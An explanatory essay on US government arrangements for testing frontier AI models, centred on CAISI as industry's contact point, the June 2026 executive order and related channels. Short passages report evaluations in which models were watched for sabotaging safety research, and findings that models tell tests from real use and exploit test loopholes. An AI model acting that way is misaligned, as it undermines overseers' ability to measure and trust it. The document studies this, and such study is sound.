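# A single government contact point for AI testing: does it make testing more consistent?

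## What is a single contact point for AI testing, and what would consistency mean?

A single contact point for AI testing is one government body that AI companies deal with when the state wants to examine their models. The United States created something close to one on June 3, 2025, when the Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), CAISI was to be "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. Government" for testing and joint research on commercial AI systems. The centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's agency for measurement and technical standards. It took the name CAISSI in autumn 2026, and its web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super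 Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still describes it as the primary point of contact.

The department called the centre the "primary" contact, which leaves room for others, and in the same statement told it to coordinate with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and with the intelligence agencies. The department also gave the centre the lead on *unclassified* evaluations of national security risks, which leaves open who leads the classified ones. NIST's later paraphrases differ slightly. *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, from December 2025, refers to testing and research on frontier AI in particular. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from May 2026, returns to commercial AI and adds the development of best practice.

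A single contact point is appealing because it gives everyone one government body to deal with on AI testing. Whether this makes testing more consistent depends on what that body does and on what "consistent" means.

### Models, evaluations and standards

The models in question are general-purpose models, which the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes as able to perform a wide variety of tasks. A frontier model is one of the most capable of these at a given time, so a model that was at the frontier last year may not be now.

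An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. In the simplest kind, an evaluator runs a list of questions with known answers through the model, and a program marks the replies. Other evaluations place the model in a simulated situation and observe what it does. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) gave models the role of a research assistant inside a simulated AI company and watched for sabotage of safety research. UK AISI is the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body. Pre-deployment evaluations take place before the public gets the model. Bengio and colleagues report that these have become harder to do reliably because models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the test.

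A test method is the written procedure for one such test. It specifies which questions to include, how to phrase them, what settings to run the model under, and how to score the output. A standard is a published document that many parties agree to follow. It may contain a test method, set a requirement for a product, or only define vocabulary. According to NIST, AI standards exist partly to get people to agree on concepts and terms, because evaluation methods cannot be compatible without that agreement.

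Writing a standard is separate from checking whether anyone meets it. The International Trade Administration, another Commerce Department agency, calls the checking "conformity assessment". That covers laboratory tests, certificates that a product meets a requirement, and accreditation, in which an authority confirms that testers are competent. Most of this is still little developed for frontier AI. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from January 2026, NIST acknowledged that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge", and it offered draft guidance for voluntary use.

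### Why the government has to ask

Before a model is released, outsiders can use it only if its developer lets them. A government that wants to test it can pass a law that compels access, or it can ask the developer. In the American arrangement, companies work with the centre voluntarily, according to NIST.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, divide what a tester needs from the company into access to the model, information about the model, and time. With black-box access, the tester can send the model prompts and read its answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigned to possible words. White-box access gives the tester full access to the model, including the ability to train it further. Deeper access makes testers more likely to catch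 a dangerous capability that prompting alone would miss. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues found that outside evaluators get inconsistent access in practice and often have days when they would want weeks. UK AISI and the private evaluator Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Waiting until the model is on sale doesn't solve the problem, because any harm may already be under way by then. The public version also has guardrails that can hide what the model could do without them, and usage limits that can stop a tester from running enough trials for a reliable result. Companies therefore often give the American centre a version with the safeguards reduced or removed, a practice NIST described when it announced its May 2026 agreements.

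A company might understandably hesitate over that. The probabilities that make grey-box testing useful can also reveal a model's size and architecture. A tester who visits several rivals may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. A list of ways around a model's safeguards would also be dangerous if it leaked. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks with precautions already used in other industries, such as nondisclosure agreements, temporary accounts and supervised reading rooms, though they admit that these take staff time companies may not have. A single contact point could plausibly help, since a company would negotiate one set of precautions instead of perhaps five. But it would also put a lot of secrets in one place. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, has a similar worry about federal systems in general. Its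 *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that sensitive model details that accumulate there may attract attackers.

The government also brings sensitive knowledge, money and computing power to testing. Tests that touch on national security need very sensitive knowledge, and the British government argued in the institute's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), that only governments can run them. A company can hardly check whether its model reveals a classified weapons detail if nobody at the company is allowed to know that detail. The UK AI Security Institute reports funding of £66 million a year and priority access to public computing resources worth more than £1.5 billion.

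Still, the company controls the access that the tester needs. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) draw on earlier work to argue that researchers in this position face an unspoken pressure to avoid findings that might end their access. That pressure is one possible route to regulatory capture, which can happen without a bribe or even without anyone noticing. A public body is captured when it comes to serve the interests of those it oversees, or of some other outside party, instead of the public's.

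### Four jobs under one name

"Contact point" sounds like a modest job. In discussions of AI testing it can stand for any of these, or all of them at once:

1. Receiving companies: answering their questions, agreeing terms with them, taking in their models and documents.
2. Coordinating agencies, so that departments share expertise and don't each demand the same thing.
3. Running the tests, or setting how others run them.
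4. Deciding what follows from a result, for instance whether a company has to fix something or hold back a release.

A body can do the first of these jobs and none of the others. NIST runs one such body. World Trade Organization rules require each member country to keep an office that answers questions about its product regulations, and the American office is NIST's *U.S. Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT) Enquiry Point and Notification Authority*. If a foreign government objects to a proposed American rule, the office files the objection on the public docket and forwards it to the responsible agencies "for consideration and response". It doesn't test the disputed product or rule on the objection, but it can still be an excellent contact point if it passes on what it receives promptly and to the right people.

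The June 2025 statement gave the AI centre much more than that. Its task list includes signing agreements with developers, coordinating with other departments, leading evaluations and helping to write guidelines, so the first three jobs are all there in some measure. The fourth is missing: nothing on the list lets the centre block a release. When a decision about individual models did come up a year later, it went elsewhere. Under an executive order of June 2026, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency determines which models count as "covered frontier models" on account of their cyber capabilities. NIST has only a consulting part in designing the process. (The order also disclaims any mandatory licensing, so even that determination stops well short of a power to forbid.)

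Britain divides the jobs differently, separating testing from regulation. UK AISI runs tests, but its founding paper states that it "is not a regulator" and will not be responsible for release decisions. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, regards this as a gap. It argued in July 2026 that UK AISI has excellent technical capacity but depends on companies' cooperation and has no connection to regulatory action, as reported in MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). A supporter of the arrangement might reply that companies give UK AISI access partly because it cannot punish them.

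Different organisations can control different parts of AI testing. Adan and colleagues distinguish authority over the design of an evaluation from authority over the computers, data, money and model access it runs on. They open with a 2025 exercise by an international network of government testing institutes. Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but nothing in the published record indicates that they ran the models. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise and its main testing. Similarly, a government body that advertises itself as the place where AI testing happens could be only designing the tests or only running them, with another organisation doing the rest.

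### Four things "consistent" could mean

Consistency most plainly means that companies with comparable models face comparable tests, on similar terms and with similar depth of access. Voluntary arrangements make this hard. The Congressional Research Service points out that NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not include all the frontier companies. The centre announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI only in May 2026. Signing an agreement doesn't guarantee equal terms either. In their sabotage tests, Souly and colleagues could read the full chain of thought (the working a model writes out before answering) of Anthropic's models, but not that of OpenAI's GPT-5. This is a single case, but it shows that having one tester doesn't by itself produce equal treatment.

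Consistency can also mean that different testers get the same result when they test the same model. This is usually called reproducibility, and it is harder to achieve than it sounds. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the same group of government institutes under its new name, lists many settings that can change a score, including how much effort the model may spend on reasoning and which firm hosts it. Two hosts can serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities. Some variation remains even when the tester sets the model's randomness to zero.

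The number of attempts a tester allows also affects the result. Suppose a model solves a task one time in five. A tester who allows one attempt will find a success rate of about 20%. A tester who allows ten attempts and counts any success will find about 89%, because the chance of ten failures in a row is 0.8^10 (assuming the attempts are independent). Both testers are correct, but they have measured different things. The government institutes ran a joint exercise on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with tools, mainly to understand problems of method like this one, with the scores as a secondary concern. They reported on it in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026).

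Consistency also means that results can be compared over time. If a score rises from 40 to 60 between spring and autumn, readers need to know whether the models improved or the test changed. Records of the model version, the settings and the exact code help. But a tester can't use the same test for ever. Once the leading models all score near the top, the test no longer distinguishes between them, and developers may by then have trained on its questions, deliberately or not. The tester eventually has to introduce a harder test, and its scores can't be compared directly with the earlier ones.

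Finally, consistency may refer to the demands that different agencies or countries make on a company. Demands are compatible if a company can meet them all without contradiction or pointless repetition, even if they aren't identical. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators, and Charnock and colleagues complain that it doesn't specify what this means in practice. The American order of June 2026 invites developers to give the government up to 30 days with a covered model before other trusted partners receive it. Perhaps one round of testing could satisfy both, but nothing in the two arrangements ensures it.

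These aims can conflict. A prompt that suits one company's model may confuse another's, so giving both exactly the same prompts can understate what the second could do, even though it looks like equal treatment. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore recommends identical scoring in every case but lets the prompts vary with the purpose of the test.

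The answer may well differ for each kind of consistency. A body that only deals with companies and coordinates agencies might make the agencies' demands more compatible and the treatment of companies somewhat more even, since both depend on who negotiates with whom. It is much less clear how such a body would make two testers' results agree or keep scores comparable from year to year. Those depend on test methods and record-keeping, which a contact point can change directly only if it also runs the tests or sets the methods.

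## What has the United States set up, and is it still a single contact point?

The American arrangement began in August 2024, when the US AI Safety Institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after their release. The institute came out of the Biden administration's AI policy, and President Trump revoked the executive order behind that policy in January 2025, as the law firm Ropes & Gray recounts. But the testing unit stayed open and became CAISI in June 2025.

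In July 2025 the administration published its AI Action Plan, a long list of assignments for federal agencies. Seventeen went to CAISI, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, a recruitment page that also describes the unit's work. They cover measurement science, coordination between agencies, voluntary standards, security research, national security evaluations and the analysis of global competition in AI. That is a broad portfolio for a unit that companies know mainly as a tester. In a March 2026 update on its AI work, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for CAISI:

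- spreading AI through the US economy
- shaping the international environment in favour of American AI
- tracking competition with China
- supporting secure deployment
- protecting American AI from adversaries

Testing helps with several of these, but being industry's contact point is not itself on the list.

The unit has six teams. One evaluates how well models can hack, another covers chemistry and biology, and a third, Frontier Assessment, works with the leading companies on pre-deployment evaluations. Two more study the security of AI agents and the performance of AI in real workplaces. The sixth, Partnerships, manages the agreements with companies, so it is the contact point in the most literal sense.

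### The agreements of May 2026

On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST added that it had renegotiated its previously announced partnerships to match CAISI's new directives. It didn't name those partners, but they were presumably OpenAI and Anthropic. If so, five developers would have roughly equivalent agreements with CAISI.

Under these agreements, CAISI can evaluate a model before and after its public release and do joint research with the developer. Testing can take place in classified environments. Evaluators from other parts of government may take part and regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies that CAISI convenes. The agreements also provide for information-sharing, which NIST expects to lead to voluntary product improvements. NIST's summary includes no requirement that a company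 act on a finding.

By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased state-of-the-art models, so companies were using the channel. It's hard to tell whether they got comparable tests, because NIST didn't break the total down by company, subject or depth. The total could include both month-long examinations and automated runs that took an afternoon.

Still, the United States probably came closest to having a single contact point in early May 2026. The main developers dealt with one office, and other agencies could join the testing through a group that office ran. Four weeks later, the president signed an order that set up another channel.

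### The May draft

Several senior officials were worried by Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company had restricted in April because it could break into software. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent pushed hardest for a response, according to Frazier's *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them* (2026). This pressure led to a draft of a new executive order on cyber resilience and the pre-deployment evaluation of sufficiently capable models, but Trump pulled it hours before the planned signing. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) attributes the delay to concerns about regulation.

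In Frazier's account of how that happened, David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser, reportedly made two arguments to the president. He argued that the order might slow American companies down while they held only a narrow lead over China. He also argued that the companies were already cooperating with the government before release, citing CAISI's testing agreements as part of his evidence. The existing contact point was therefore a decent argument against building a second channel, though that argument held for less than a month.

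People disagree about how far the signed order differs from the draft. The two look much alike on the cybersecurity clearinghouse, an office for collecting and fixing software flaws. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* describes a readout of the draft in which the Treasury would set up the clearinghouse with help from the White House, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the government's lead civilian cyber agency. The signed order has the Treasury set it up in consultation with the same three. Both texts provide for evaluating powerful models before release. FedScoop (2026) reported that Bessent, at a Senate hearing the day after the signing, disputed that the administration had scaled the order back from earlier drafts.

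The episode also showed confusion about who was in charge. Congress created the Office of the National Cyber Director in 2021 to have one person in the White House coordinate cyber policy. Yet Bessent reportedly stepped in because he thought the director, Sean Cairncross, was moving too slowly, and neither man had advance notice that Trump would postpone the signing. Frazier attributes part of the problem to the office's design, citing an earlier analysis by John Costello and Mark Montgomery. They observed that Congress gave the director functions but few independent powers, so the job depends on closeness to the president. Frazier wants Congress to copy the law on the US Trade Representative, which gives that official "primary responsibility" for trade policy.

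CAISI's position is even weaker than the cyber director's, which has a basis in statute. CAISI's status as primary contact comes from a statement by the commerce secretary, who cannot require the Treasury or the Pentagon to send companies to it.

### Executive Order 14409, step by step

Trump signed the order on June 2, 2026. Section 3, which deals with frontier models, puts three officials in charge of the design work: the Secretary of the Treasury; the Secretary of War (the administration's preferred title for the defense secretary), acting through the director of the NSA; and the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of CISA. They had 60 days and had to consult the White House chief of staff through the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, and the Secretary of Commerce through the director of NIST.

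Their first task was to develop a classified process for testing how capable a model is at advanced cyber operations. The process must also produce a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company isn't guaranteed to see its model's results.

The NSA director makes the determination. Read strictly, the sentence in the White House's text of the order could refer only to where the threshold lies, but Ropes & Gray interpret it as giving the NSA the final say on designation. Either way, under the order the director consults the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the director of CISA and other Pentagon representatives at this point. The order does not list Commerce or NIST here, so NIST is consulted on how to build the process but is not assured of being consulted when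 the NSA applies it.

The officials also had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. It has to let a developer do three things:

1. Ask the government whether a model under development counts as covered.
2. Give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to "other trusted partners".
3. Work with the government to choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure such as banks and utilities.

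In the text, the 30 days end at the release to trusted partners, although news reports often describe them as the period before public release. The partner release may come well before the public launch, so a company could hand over its model more than 30 days before ordinary customers see it.

The order doesn't mention CAISI or specify which office a developer should contact. It refers to engaging "the Federal Government", which leaves the problem that a contact point is supposed to solve. CAISI could still serve as the contact point, since it reports directly to the NIST director, whom the three departments must consult, but the order doesn't require this.

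Ropes & Gray call the selection of the NSA "a significant institutional choice" because an intelligence agency, rather than a civilian body like NIST, now leads on judging commercial products. They note that developers may not know in advance whether their models meet a secret threshold, and that the public can't comment on the criteria, as it usually can when federal agencies set standards. Foreign developers may also hesitate to give a model to an American signals intelligence agency. Ropes & Gray also warn that if most large companies join a voluntary scheme, it can become a standard that the rest feel obliged to meet. That is a prediction, and the order disclaims any licensing scheme.

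There are good reasons to give this work to the NSA. Cyber tests may draw on secret knowledge of how governments attack networks, and publishing the tests would help attackers. CAISI had the lead only on unclassified evaluations, so the order arguably fills a gap. But the NSA's work overlaps with CAISI's, because CAISI has its own team for evaluating offensive hacking ability and its May agreements allow for classified testing. A developer with a model that is very good at hacking now has reason to talk to both the NSA and CAISI.

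### Individual models in June and July

The government dealt with particular models before the framework was in place. In June it effectively took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market by putting export controls on them, according to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. It then worked with Anthropic on the models' security before they became available again. It also worked closely with OpenAI before GPT-5.6 came out on July 9. On July 21, Google said it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release.

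Forlini does not identify the office that handled the company in any of these cases. CAISI may have done much of the technical work. But the Anthropic case is the only one here in which the government kept a model from customers. It did so with export controls, which another part of the Commerce Department, the Bureau of Industry and Security, ordinarily handles. Neither the contact-point designation nor the June order would have been enough to keep the model from customers.

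### The framework finished in August

A White House official said the framework was complete by its August 1 deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, and that the official said talks now included "many more" companies. On August 4, White House staff went through the document with industry representatives. Forlini names Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic among those present, along with some smaller companies. She also calls the document a draft and says it was unclear whether it was final, which doesn't quite match the official's statement that the framework was complete.

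The White House decided not to publish its framework for testing AI models. Three sources told Axios that only participating companies would learn the details (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026), and CBS News found the framework still unpublished on September 10 (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Much of what the public knows about its contents therefore comes from the June order, which required it to include terms for confidentiality, security against insiders, intellectual property and nondisclosure while the government holds a model.

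*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the policy who said it would focus on the best models from American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. It would not apply to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. This exemption would cover the strongest Chinese open models as well as American ones. It makes practical sense for models that are already downloadable, since the government needs no agreement to test them. But the government would still need an agreement to test an open model in development, when a warning would be most useful because nobody can recall the weights after release.

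As of August, Axios couldn't establish who the trusted partners would be or whether foreign governments could qualify. The White House was also still deciding what NIST and CISA would do in the evaluations, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The public record up to December doesn't show whether the framework will send every covered model to the centre for testing or bypass the centre altogether.

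CISA's part is uncertain for a different reason. It had lost roughly a third of its workforce since the start of 2025, and Axios reported in May that it hadn't received initial access to Mythos, though other agencies had. Even before the June order gave CISA a part in designing the new office, an industry source said, the cuts and doubts about the agency's future had made it harder for companies to know whom to share threat information with.

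### Two channels with narrower jobs

The clearinghouse launched as Gold Eagle on July 14, 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse*. The Treasury runs it with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Companies, operators of critical infrastructure and open-source software providers use it to find software flaws with AI, decide which are most urgent and distribute patches.

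Gold Eagle uses AI to test ordinary software and doesn't evaluate the AI itself. It is still relevant because the same developers deal with it and its findings can help in judging a model's capabilities. If a model finds hundreds of serious flaws for the clearinghouse, that is fairly direct evidence of what it could do for an attacker. The order doesn't require the Treasury to pass such evidence to the centre.

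NIST divides its AI work between the centre and its Information Technology Laboratory, which started a separate testing programme, the AI Technology Evaluation, in July 2026. Developers can volunteer their models for tests on "blind" data, which NIST keeps in a closed environment so that nobody can train on the questions beforehand. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* lists the first tasks, which involve analysing images from quantum science, genomics and public safety with models that handle both images and text.

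This is closer to a scientific competition than to a national security check, and a researcher who enters an image model has little reason to go through the centre. Dividing the work this way seems sensible, but it means that even within NIST, a company can bring a model to more than one place for testing, and "AI testing at NIST" can refer to two programmes with different methods and purposes.

### The accord and the task force

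On September 29, 2026, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI in general. In an executive order the same day, Trump told agencies to use the term. NIST is revising its communications to comply, which is why CAISSI has an extra S.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord, which is two pages long and sets out four layers of control. Each company should monitor what its models can do and how they behave, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, during training and after deployment. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and then an independent external auditor or evaluator should check it too. Finally, an independent committee of the board should receive the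 reports and make sure the company fixes any problems they identify. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

The White House announced commitments with deadlines after a meeting with the companies on December 3, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post. The report lists SpaceX where Mascellino lists Elon Musk's xAI. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting its controls in place. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same date.

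Somewhat oddly, the companies have to hire the auditors a month before they must have the minimum standards that an auditor would presumably check against. They could also hire six different auditors, each with its own method. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, which might make their methods more alike. But that is much the same work as writing the guidelines the centre helps with, and neither Mascellino nor Reuters mentions a role for the centre.

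The accord and the centre's agreements also cover different companies. Microsoft signed an agreement with CAISI in May but isn't among the accord's six signatories. Meta and Nvidia signed the accord, but neither was among the developers named in the 2024 or May 2026 announcements.

A new task force handles the government's side of the accord. Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it and coordinate the federal effort on AI. *Trump Names National Intelligence Director Jay Clayton to Lead Federal AI Task Force* (2026), an Associated Press story in Broadband Breakfast, lists three other members: the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. None of the three comes from Commerce or NIST. The group reports to the president and the chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

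The task force adopted its charter on October 15 and has 120 days from then to do its work, so it should finish around mid-February 2027. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the group agreed to commission a report on AI risk from the president's council of science advisers. The report will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual-use applications, and the control and accountability of models. The assignment went to the advisers even though the centre has teams working on at least the first two of these subjects. The advisers may draw on the centre's results.

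### Which jobs does the centre still hold alone?

The table lists the federal channels through which an AI company might deal with testing or its consequences in December 2026.

| Channel | Responsible body | Subject | Legal basis | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing agreements | The centre (CAISSI), in NIST | Capabilities and national security risks of commercial models | Commerce secretary's designation, AI Action Plan, voluntary agreements | Receives companies, runs evaluations, convenes agencies, drafts voluntary guidelines |
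| Classified benchmarking | NSA, Treasury and CISA; NSA director determines | Advanced cyber capabilities | Executive Order 14409, section 3(a) | Measures models and determines which are covered |
| Voluntary framework | The same three bodies design it; day-to-day roles unpublished | Early access to covered models | Executive Order 14409, section 3(b) | Takes in models for up to 30 days, helps choose trusted partners |
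| Gold Eagle | Treasury | Flaws in software | Executive Order 14409, section 2(d) | Coordinates finding and patching; doesn't evaluate models |
| AI Technology Evaluation | NIST's Information Technology Laboratory | Performance on scientific and public safety tasks | NIST programme, voluntary | Runs tests on blind data |
| Export controls | Not named in reports of the June 2026 case | Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Export control powers | Kept models off the market until Anthropic improved security |
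| Accord | Six companies and their auditors, with the White House task force | Companies' internal controls | Voluntary accord, no legal force | Companies and auditors check; task force follows progress |

The centre's title gives it the job of dealing with companies, but it no longer does this alone. White House staff went through the August framework with companies, and the task force meets them about the accord. The centre still has the only standing agreements on general pre-deployment testing that the government has announced, so NIST can fairly call it the "primary" contact.

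The centre's role in coordinating agencies has shrunk more. The TRAINS Taskforce still brings experts from across government into its evaluations. But three other departments lead on cyber, with NIST advising, and Clayton's group now has the job of coordinating the whole federal effort. The White House has also involved itself in how the centre runs and what it publishes, which bears on the centre's independence.

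The centre is the only channel in the table through which the government tests frontier models for dangerous chemical or biological abilities before release. The accord asks companies to monitor those risks, but their own staff and the auditors they hire will do the checking. The centre shares cyber testing with the NSA, and the unpublished framework leaves open how they divide the work. If the framework sends covered models to the centre's cyber team, the centre is more important than it appears in the table, and companies may notice little difference from May.

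The centre was never responsible for deciding what to do about test results. The NSA director now makes one such decision, on which models are covered, and in June the government made a much stronger one by using export controls.

The centre may still be the only federal office that wants to test an ordinary chatbot upgrade before release. A company whose new model is exceptionally good at hacking could need to deal with the centre for its testing agreement, the NSA for a designation, and whichever office runs the 30-day window. If the company signed the accord, it also needs an auditor by 31 December.

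## Would one contact point spare companies conflicting demands?

One argument for a single contact point is that it reduces the number of relationships to manage. Six developers signed the September accord, and the U.S. Department of Commerce told the centre to coordinate with five government bodies, counting the intelligence agencies as one. If every developer deals with every body, there are 6 × 5 = 30 relationships. If they all go through a hub, each developer and each body has one relationship with it, for a total of 6 + 5 = 11.

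A single contact point eliminates more relationships as more developers and agencies join. Ten developers and five agencies would need 50 relationships if each developer dealt with each agency, but 15 if they all went through the contact point. Two developers and two agencies would need four either way.

But reducing the number of relationships doesn't necessarily reduce the number of demands. If each of the five agencies keeps its own test and sends it through the hub, each of the six developers still faces five tests, for a total of 30 demands. If three agencies agree to share a test while the other two keep theirs, each developer faces three tests and the total is 18. It falls to six only if all five agencies accept the same test. A hub can cut the relationships to 11 just by passing messages along, but cutting the demands requires the agencies to agree or somebody to overrule them.

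Contradictory demands are even harder to resolve. Suppose one agency wants the company to delete its test logs after a month and another wants it to keep them for a year. A single contact point might notice the conflict before the company does, but one of the agencies still has to change its demand.

### What a hub could save, and on what condition

A hub reduces the number of relationships if agencies go through it instead of contacting companies themselves. But an agency in a hurry may prefer to call the company directly. If all five agencies used the hub and also kept their direct contacts, there would be 41 relationships, more than with no hub. The June 2026 order moved the American arrangement some way toward this mix of hub and direct contact.

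A single set of access and confidentiality terms saves a company work only if the terms bind everyone who receives material through the hub. Evaluators from across government can join the centre's tests, so a company would want each evaluator's agency to make the same promises about who may see an unreleased model, what they may copy and when they must delete it.

Few people understand both frontier models and, say, the design of pathogens, so five agencies recruiting separately would compete for them. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), a non-profit that the large developers support, told the White House that the government has knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats that doesn't exist elsewhere. A hub can pool this knowledge if the agencies lend it their specialists and it has money for its own staff. FedScoop reported that the centre received $10 million in fiscal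 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, and that Representative Jay Obernolte had offered an amendment to raise the figure to $100 million.

Some of that knowledge is classified. With a single contact point, a company could get security clearances for a few employees and receive warnings from one office. That office would need cleared staff and secure computers powerful enough to run frontier models, and the agencies that own the classified information would have to trust the office with it.

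Finally, a hub that tests several companies' models can apply lessons from one to the next. A tester who finds a way around one model's safeguards can try the same method on a rival's. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes plans to develop shared datasets, frameworks and workflows with NIST, which could spread such lessons more systematically. But a company's agreement has to let the hub reuse what it learns, which makes strict confidentiality harder to maintain. The hub might reuse an attack method while keeping the first company's results private, but the method itself can reveal a weakness that the first company hasn't fixed yet.

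### Who wants one, and why

The Commerce Department never really argued that a single contact would reduce conflicting demands. In its 2025 statement, it emphasized using its scientific and industrial expertise to understand AI systems and find their vulnerabilities. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security. The department also asked the centre to guard American technology against burdensome foreign regulation, so the office that companies contact about testing argues for their interests abroad as well.

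OpenAI had made the fuller case less than three months earlier. Lehane (2025), the company's vice president of global affairs, asked the White House for a single, efficient "front door" to the federal government that would coordinate expertise from the whole national security community. Commerce would oversee it, perhaps by "reimagining" the AI Safety Institute. In an interview reported by Insurance Journal (2025), Lehane suggested the institute as the main point of contact. The June designation closely resembles this request, though the timing alone doesn't prove that OpenAI's filing led to it.

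Lehane wanted much more than a single contact point. Participation would be voluntary, and companies that took part would get classified threat intelligence, protection for the information they shared and easier routes to government contracts. They would also get liability protections, including exemption from state rules on frontier model security. Lehane complained that 781 AI-related bills had been proposed in the states that year, and acknowledged that only Congress could override state law.

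Other developers asked for different things. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members then included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, wanted voluntary testing by government experts and better coordination among the security agencies. It didn't ask for a single contact, and it suggested test facilities at bodies such as Sandia National Laboratories. According to Peter Wildeford's summary in *Anthropic's submission to the White House's RFI on AI policy* (2025), Anthropic wanted the government to keep the institute in the Commerce Department and to make pre-deployment testing mandatory once models reached the third of the company's own safety levels. Anthropic later also asked for continued investment in CAISI, in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*. Microsoft said it was working with CAISI because governments have expertise that no one else has. It announced an agreement with UK AISI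 at the same time, so it has at least two contact points.

BSA (2026), a trade association for business software companies, called CAISI "the right institutional home" for evaluation science and for bringing companies together voluntarily. SIIA, another software association, had joined more than 60 organisations in urging Congress to establish the institute in law. Congress still hadn't done so when CAISI announced its new agreements in May 2026, as Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026) noted.

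In June 2026, OpenAI made a larger proposal in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, asking Congress to make CAISI permanent, fund it properly and let it hire quickly at competitive pay. CAISI's director would report to the commerce secretary or another senior cabinet official. Other departments would have to lend it staff and data immediately, and it would get access to classified computing. These requests match the conditions for pooled expertise and a classified route quite well, which suggests OpenAI didn't think the centre met them yet. A companion post, *Building A Stronger AI Safety Authority*, describes the goal as a "primary authority" for frontier AI safety, which is a much bigger role than primary contact.

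Once CAISI had the capacity, companies would have to submit the most capable models to it for evaluation before release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and if it missed a legal deadline, the company could release the model without penalty. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a marked-up critique of the blueprint, points out that the requirement therefore constrains companies only to the extent that CAISI can keep up with evaluations. If CAISI were understaffed, companies would still have to submit their models but might well hear nothing before launch.

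OpenAI had asked for a single contact point, but it also wanted several testers and rejected the idea of a "single institutional gatekeeper". Under its proposal, companies could still give their models to outside evaluators before or alongside CAISI's review, and organisations certified by CAISI would carry out their own periodic assessments.

### One contact or one lenient rule?

Companies often ask for a single contact point and a single national rule together, but a government can provide either without the other. The number of offices doesn't determine how strict or varied their requirements are. Creating a federal contact point doesn't change state laws, and a company can still have to deal with several agencies under a federal law that overrides those state laws.

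In May, BSA praised CAISI as a place for voluntary work. In July, in a letter to the Senate Commerce Committee, BSA (2026) asked for a single national standard to replace a patchwork of state laws. The July request concerns what companies must do, regardless of whom they talk to about it.

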